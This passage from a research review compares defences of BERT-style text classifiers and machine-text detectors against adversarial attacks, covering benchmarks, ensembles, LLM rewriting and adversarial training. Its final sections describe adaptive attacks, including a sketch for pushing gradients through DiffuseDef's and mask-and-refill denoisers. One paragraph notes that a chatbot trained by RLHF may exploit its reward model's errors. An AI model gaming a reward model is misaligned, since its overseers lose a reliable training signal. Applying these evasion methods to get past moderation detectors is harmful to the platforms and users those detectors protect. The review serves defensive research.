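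LLM-SGA with BERT alone is further evidence for rewriting, since it too changes the text the classifier reads and leaves the classifier as it is. It did better than LLM-puri under three attacks but worse under TREPAT, which succeeded 23.3% of the time against LLM-SGA and 19.8% against LLM-puri. LLM-SGA may have done worse there because it still counts the prediction for the attacked text.

### Unequal terms in the first experiment

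The ensemble baselines had five networks, while the others had only BERT. Chai and colleagues did not include a plain average of five undefended networks, which would have shown how much the extra models contribute by themselves. In their own method, LLM-SGA, going from one model to five lowered the ExplainDrive attack's success rate by 12 points, which gives a rough idea of that contribution. The ensembles beat LLM-puri by 8 to 13 points under the same attack, so the number of models could account for most or all of their lead.

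LLM-puri had another kind of extra resource, a large language model that rewrites the text. The learning-based baselines needed only as much computation to run as a single BERT, except for the two random-noise methods, which classify several versions of each text. A platform that has to screen every post may care as much about this difference in computation as about the success rates.

The choice of baselines also favours rewriting and ensembles. Chai and colleagues left out FreeLB++ and temperature scaling, the best active methods in the other two benchmarks. There was also little reason to expect two of their baselines, FIM and FTML, to resist paraphrases. The poor results for the eight baselines are therefore stronger evidence against those particular methods than against their families.

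Small test sets limit how finely the defences can be ranked. PHEME has 643 test texts. If a detector labels 550 correctly before the attack, a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of LLM-puri and ARDEL under TREPAT could easily be due to chance. The 18-point gap between LLM-puri and OutReg under the same attack is much too large for that. ETHOS has only 100 test texts. If 80 are initially labelled correctly, the margin is about nine points, and repeating the training 20 times on the same test texts would not reduce it.

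It is also unclear whether the attacks could query each defended system. In their main text, Chai and colleagues say they used the four attacks to generate adversarial texts from the test set and then computed a success rate for each detector. They may have run the attacks anew against each system or used a single set of texts for all of them.

The results suggest that new adversarial texts were generated against at least the systems that retrain BERT. Si and colleagues showed that retraining alone defeats many saved adversarial texts. If all the texts in this experiment had targeted one undefended BERT, the retrained versions should have clearly outperformed it, but FIM and FAT did not.

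Running new attacks against the rewriting defences would have taken a lot of computation. At 100 queries per text, running four attacks on 643 texts 20 times takes about five million queries, and LLM-puri needs a rewrite for each one. If Chai and colleagues instead tested the rewriters on adversarial texts generated beforehand, which are easier to defend against, that could explain some of LLM-puri's lead over the retrained classifiers.

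### The second experiment: every baseline gets the missing parts

In their second experiment, Chai and colleagues compared ARHOCD, their full detector, with baselines that had similar resources. Every baseline received the same five networks. Baselines that did not generate variants of a text used SAFER's random synonym replacement, and those without a way to combine predictions used DNE's margin-based weights. The passive baselines also received adversarial training.

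This makes the comparison with ARHOCD fairer, but the comparison is no longer between families. The enhanced version of OutReg, for example, combines regularisation, random noise and an ensemble. The next table gives ExplainDrive's success rates against seven baselines on PHEME. No defence had been trained on texts from this attack.

| Defence | First experiment | Second experiment, with added parts |
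|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 61.4% | 17.5% |
| OutReg | 56.5% | 17.5% |
| AT | 63.4% | 16.3% |
| MRAT | 73.0% | 15.4% |
| FAT | 72.1% | 26.4% |
| ARText | 27.0% | 15.1% |
| EnsSel | 21.9% | 18.4% |

MRAT improved from barely better than no defence to almost as good as the best baseline. EnsSel, the best of the seven in the first experiment, did worse than five of the others. Most of the improvement probably comes from the shared parts, especially the five networks. The stored test texts may also have been easier to defend against than attacks aimed at each defence.

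Chai and colleagues name MRAT as the best baseline against the new attack, which had a success rate of 15.38% against MRAT and 13.16% against ARHOCD. But their table gives a lower rate for ARText, 15.11%. They may have chosen MRAT for its accuracy under attack, 82.05%, and then quoted the attack's success rate against it. The difference between the two baselines is much smaller than the variation between runs, so neither is clearly better. ARHOCD's advantage is 2.2 points over MRAT and just under 2 over ARText.

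LLM-puri was the best baseline against the three known attacks. It also had the highest recall of all thirteen baselines against the new attack. Recall is the share of texts in a class that a detector identifies correctly.

| Detector | Recall, known attacks | Recall, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| MRAT with added parts | 81.7% | 79.9% |
| LLM-puri with added parts | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| ARHOCD | 85.5% | 82.6% |

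LLM-puri becomes quite similar to ARHOCD when it has five adversarially trained networks and a way to weight their predictions. The remaining gap of two to three points is therefore a better estimate of what ARHOCD's particular design adds than the large gaps in the first experiment.

### Where the three benchmarks overlap

No defence appears in all three benchmarks, so the rankings differ partly because the researchers compared different methods. Two defences, SAFER and adding attacked texts, appear in both Li and colleagues' benchmark and Chai and colleagues' first experiment. The table gives the success rates of the synonym attacks in each study.

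| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextFooler | PHEME, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Attacked texts added | 58.9% | 79.5% | 48.7% |
| SAFER | 66.1% | 57.8% | 47.2% |

Both defences helped on all three datasets, but close to half of the attacks or more still succeeded in every case. The two groups agree on this. SAFER looks strong in the 2021 benchmark and weak in Chai and colleagues' 2025 benchmark mainly because it was compared with different defences. In 2021 these were other ways of training or sampling from a single BERT, and in 2025 they were language-model rewriting and groups of five networks.

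PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT appear in both of the other benchmarks, and here the results differ more. They raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 6 to 19 points in the 2021 tests but by only 2 to 4 points on SST-2 in Wang and Lin's. The two benchmarks used different texts and set different limits on the attacker. Li and colleagues capped the share of words TextFooler could change, whereas Wang and Lin used the default settings of a public attack library, and most attacks of this kind have no such cap. A modest improvement in robustness can be enough against an attacker who may change only a tenth of the words but almost useless against one who has no limit.

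The order of the defences also depends on the measure used. Chai and colleagues' worst-case ranking depends almost entirely on ExplainDrive, which had the highest success rate against every system except EnsSel. SAFER is slightly better than AT in that ranking, but AT is better by almost six points under TREPAT alone. Neither of the earlier benchmarks included a paraphrase attack, so FreeLB++ and temperature scaling, which came first in them, have no result to compare with LLM-puri's 19.8%.

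## What each family assumes about the attacker and the training data

A defence can do well in a benchmark because it relies on information that a platform does not have, such as the attacker's synonym list. The table lists what each family needs, what it covers and what its drawbacks are. A dagger (†) marks cells where defences in the same family differ.

| Family | Knows the attack method? | Knows the synonym set? | Kind of change covered | Data beyond labelled texts | Classifier retrained? | Cost per prediction |
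|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | † TextShield and ATINTER: yes. RTD-Guard and LLM-puri: no | No, though FGWS and TextShield use lists of their own | † Detectors: misspelt or odd words. Rewriters: any rewording | † Attacked texts for TextShield, ATINTER and FGWS | No | † RTD-Guard: about 4 times normal. Rewriters: at least one generated text |
| Random noise | No | † SAFER: yes, for its certificate. Others: no | † Swapped words. AdaptDel: also inserted and deleted words | † SAFER: synonym list. MASKFil and MaskPure: gap-filling model | † Yes, except MaskPure, Sample Shielding and AdvFooler | † About 10 to 100 classifications. AdvFooler: one |
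| Structure-based | No | † Interval bounds and S-GBT's certificates: yes. Others: no | † Bounding methods: listed synonyms. Others: no stated limit | † Synonym sets for the bounding methods | † Yes, except the manifold defence, which trains added networks | † PURE: 1.1 times normal. DiffuseDef: about 6 times |
| Regularisation | † OutReg: yes, if it uses attacked texts. Others: no | † FTML and the original OutReg: yes. Others: no | † FTML: synonyms. OutReg: changes seen in training. FIM: small vector changes | † OutReg: altered inputs. FTML: synonym list | Yes | Normal |
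| Adversarial training | † AT, MixADA, MRAT and SemRoDe: yes. PGD, FreeLB and FAT: no | † ASCC and DNE: yes. Others: only if the training attack uses one | † Changes made by the training attack, or shifts in word vectors | † Attacked texts or synonym lists. PGD, FreeLB and FAT: none | Yes | † Normal. DNE: several classifications |
| Ensemble | † ARText, ARDEL and ARHOCD: yes. EnsSel and SHIELD: no | No | Any, if the models err on different texts | † Attacked texts for ARText, ARDEL and ARHOCD | † Several models to train. SHIELD: only the last layer | † One classification per model. ARHOCD: 50, plus nine paraphrases |

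Defences that need little information about the attacker often need more computation, either for every prediction, as with LLM-puri, or during training, as with FreeLB++.

### Synonym lists that attacker and defender share

Li and colleagues measured how much three defences depend on knowing the attackers' synonyms. In their main benchmark, attackers took substitutes from word vectors adjusted for finding synonyms, while defenders built their synonym lists from GloVe, an ordinary set of word vectors. The researchers then gave the defenders the attackers' list and repeated the tests on AG News.

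| Defence | Clean: own list | Clean: attacker's list | TextFooler: own list | TextFooler: attacker's list | TextBugger: own list | TextBugger: attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 93.8% | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 93.4% | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 91.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |

Undefended BERT was 19.1% accurate under TextFooler. SAFER raised accuracy by 12.7 points with its own list and by 27.5 points with the attacker's. For all three defences, more than half of the improvement under TextFooler depended on having the attacker's list.

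About 70% of the words in the defender's synonym lists also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's lists contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. It would be more useful to know what share of the attacker's substitutes the defender's lists contained. Training on "boring" and "dreary" as substitutes for "dull" may not help much if the attacker uses "drab".

No fixed list of substitutes would be enough against BERT-Attack, which generates new ones for each sentence. A defender could merge several lists to cover more words, but very long lists reduced SAFER's clean accuracy.

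A defence can do well without sharing the attacker's synonym list. FreeLB++, which uses no synonyms, did better under both attacks than SAFER did with the attacker's list. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report results under the assumption that the defender cannot see the attacker's synonyms.

### Attacks seen in training

A defender who has the attack program can train on its output. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that gave defenders this advantage. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors of machine-written text. In one part of the competition, the organisers altered the machine-written texts in eleven ways, including misspelling, synonym swaps and paraphrase. The teams had the code for all eleven and could alter their own training texts in the same way.

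The organisers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts, then measured the share of machine-written texts it caught.

| Detector | No alteration | Synonym swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos (version 1.0.2) | 99.3% | 98.6% | 92.3% |
| Pangram | 99.3% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| USTC-BUPT | 98.1% | 97.4% | 84.0% |
| ALERT (version 1.1) | 91.8% | 87.3% | 57.7% |
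| MOSAIC-4 (unsupervised) | 75.2% | 28.5% | 71.9% |
| Average of all entries and baselines | 69.5% | 61.3% | 60.6% |

Dugan and colleagues conclude from the averages that synonym swaps and paraphrase remain difficult to detect even for teams with the attack code. Only look-alike letters had a lower average (49.2%). But the averages include detectors that were not trained on the altered texts, such as MOSAIC-4, which lost 47 points to synonym swaps. The four supervised detectors in the table lost 1 to 5 points to synonym swaps and 7 to 34 to paraphrase. Paraphrase was harder for these detectors, though the best two still caught more than 90% of paraphrased texts.

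These figures only partly apply to ordinary classifiers. The competition's program altered each text without querying the detector, and such an attack is much easier to withstand than a search like TextFooler's. But paraphrasing removes some of the evidence that a text is machine-written, while it leaves the subject of a news item unchanged. The data also contained accidental clues, such as numbered steps that appeared only in the machine-written recipes. When the organisers removed the most obvious clues, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.7% to 89.7%.

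Real attackers may use a method the defender has not trained on. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also studied detectors of machine-written text. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, in several ways and measured attack success rates to test how well protection transfers between attacks.

| Training | Mixed small edits | Paraphrase | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
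| Ordinary | 34.7% | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| On edited texts | 4.6% | 54.7% | 70.8% |
| On paraphrases | 32.3% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| RADAR | 18.8% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| GREATER-D | 8.9% | 3.5% | 6.1% |

Training on edited texts nearly stopped the edit attacks but gave limited protection against paraphrase. Training on paraphrases showed the reverse pattern, and neither had much effect on TextFooler attacks.

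RADAR and GREATER-D did much better on attacks they had not trained on. RADAR trains a detector against a paraphraser. Li, Zhang and colleagues' GREATER-D trains one against a program that replaces important words, and updates both in the same training step. Although this program only replaces words, the detector also resisted paraphrase. Resistance to new attacks may therefore depend less on the kind of change used in training than on whether the attack is updated along with the network. This would be consistent with Si and colleagues' finding that saved adversarial texts are closely fitted to the network they were made to fool. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

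Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found less benefit from paraphrases. They studied retrievers, which find documents for a search query; rerankers, which rank those documents; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. They used a language model to paraphrase each training text and added a penalty, similar to OutReg's, when the scoring model gave the two versions different scores.

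The table gives their results for rerankers. An edit attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant document to first place, and a sentence-insertion attack succeeded if the unrelated text it added raised a relevant document's score. Simple edits include misspellings and repeated or deleted words. Guided swaps use the network's gradients to choose replacements. Failed attacks are counted as taking 512 steps, the maximum.

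| Training | Simple edits: success | Simple edits: average steps | Guided swaps: average steps | Inserted sentence: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| On simple edits | 75.6% | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| On inserted text | 96.2% | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| On paraphrases | 95.9% | 114 | 55 | 21.1% |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 80.8% | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Paraphrase training made rerankers slightly easier to attack with edits and did not help against inserted sentences. It helped reward models a little, raising the average number of guided swaps from 94 to 118. Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method because the gains were small and inconsistent.

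None of the attacks in this study paraphrased a text, so it does not test whether paraphrase training protects against paraphrase. The results from *Iron Sharpens Iron* suggest that it can. The attacker in this study also had up to 512 rounds of editing to raise the score of a poor document, which is a different task from disguising a message while keeping its meaning. Training against one kind of change protected better against similar changes than against different ones, and this is the finding most likely to apply to ordinary classifiers. For example, training on simple edits also made guided swaps harder, but it did nothing to stop inserted sentences.

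Knowing the attack in advance may matter less for ensembles. Chai and colleagues kept one attack out of training, and its success rate against the ensemble ARHOCD was only 2.6 points higher than that of the known attacks.

### Changes that only affect words

The design of some defences gives reason to expect the correct label after a paraphrase. Rewriters and LLM-SGA produce new wordings, and adversarial training can include paraphrased texts. OutReg compares only the classifier's outputs, so the original and the paraphrase may differ in length. Ensembles do not depend on a particular kind of change, although a good paraphrase might fool all their members.

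The random-noise and structure-based families do not account for paraphrase, and neither do FTML, FIM or the adversarial-training methods that shift word vectors or mix synonyms. Their arguments concern substituted or deleted words, or small changes to vectors. The inserted modules, such as DiffuseDef's denoiser, could in principle correct the representation of a paraphrase, but the experiments described earlier tested them only on changes to words and characters.

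Chai and colleagues attribute the gap in random-noise defences to the difficulty of changing sentences at random, which is easy to do with characters and words. They also object that certificates assume every word is equally likely to change, although attackers choose the most influential words. Here they confuse the defender's changes with the attacker's. RanMASK hides words with equal probability, but when β is set to its maximum of 1, its proof holds whichever words the attacker replaces.

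A defence that does not account for paraphrase can still help against it. In tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, CERT-ED, which deletes words at random, lowered the success rate of paraphrase attacks from 70.6% to 32.1%, and RanMASK lowered it to 40.2%. But the benefit of random deletion depended on the network.

| Network | Paraphrase success, undefended | Paraphrase success, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
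| RoBERTa Base | 81.9% | 26.8% |
| RoBERTa Large | 30.2% | 34.7% |
| DeBERTa Base | 23.0% | 29.4% |
| DeBERTa Large | 51.7% | 25.1% |

CERT-ED made two of these four networks easier to fool, so results from one classifier are a poor guide to how well random deletion will protect another.

Rewriting assumes that the rewriter interprets the message correctly. Chai and colleagues quote an example in which "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". A language model that recognises the threat can restate it plainly. One that interprets the sentence literally might write "I'd be delighted to take you to heaven", and more paraphrases like this would only add harmless-looking texts to the average.

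### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The weakest test of a defence uses texts written to fool an undefended classifier. A stronger test runs a standard attack, such as TextFooler, against the complete defended system. In an adaptive test, the tester works out what stops the standard attack and changes the attack to try to get round it.

| What stops the standard attack | How an adaptive attack gets round it | Result |
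|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms disturb the scores | Submit several variants and average their scores | Accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points |
| Extreme confidence hides changes in the scores | Rescale the logits | The gain from a lowered temperature disappeared |
| A detector looks for rare words | Use only common substitutes | Attacks became much weaker in preliminary tests |
| A rewriter replaces misleading words | Search for texts whose rewrites also fool the classifier | ATINTER's developers ran only standard attacks |
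| Other models outvote the fooled one | Search for words that lower the combined score | ARHOCD's ablation tests used stored texts |

The results in the first three rows differ widely, and a defence's accuracy under a standard attack does not predict which one will occur.

Chai and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify assuming a well-informed attacker. This rule from cryptography holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the secret key is public. They add that the design or code of many detectors is already public, and that an attacker might infer the rest or obtain it by breaking into a network. In a random-noise defence, the closest equivalent to a secret key is the random choices made for each submission, which an attacker cannot know beforehand but can average over.

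The attacker's budget also matters. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step, and found that smaller budgets could make a model look misleadingly robust. At the full budget, simple edits fooled ordinary retrievers 99.7% of the time and retrievers with combined adversarial training 93.5% of the time. But the training raised the average number of steps from 63 to 163. That would do little to protect a model that the attacker can run privately, though it could help a platform that limits how often each user may post.

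A defence can remain vulnerable to the attack it was trained against, even if that attack changed during training. GREATER-A, the attack used to train GREATER-D, succeeded against the finished detector 46.1% of the time and needed 191 queries on average, compared with 96.6% and 63 queries against the undefended detector. TextFooler succeeded against the finished detector only 6.1% of the time, which makes the defence look much stronger.

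Reward models face an adaptive adversary in normal use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and it may learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with robust and ordinary reward models. In one of their settings, an AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with a medium-strength robust reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the original model. The robust reward models' gains therefore held up under at least some optimisation against them.

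*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) surveys defences that disturb an input or its representation and then restore it, as diffusion models do. Three of these protect text classifiers: DiffuseDef, MaskPure and the mask-and-refill method behind MASKFil. As of June 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed knew of no published adaptive attack that follows gradients back through the restoring step of any of the three, although researchers have already run such attacks on image defences.

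Such an attack would treat the restoring step and the classifier as one network, calculate how changes to the input affect the final label, and choose the most damaging change. DiffuseDef should be the easier target because its denoising layer works on vectors, so gradients can pass through all five denoising steps. The attacker would average these gradients over several draws of the random noise. Mask-and-refill methods choose actual words, and gradients cannot pass through that choice. An attacker could replace each chosen word with a weighted mixture of the candidate words' vectors, calculate gradients through the mixture, and then test the resulting text on the real defence.
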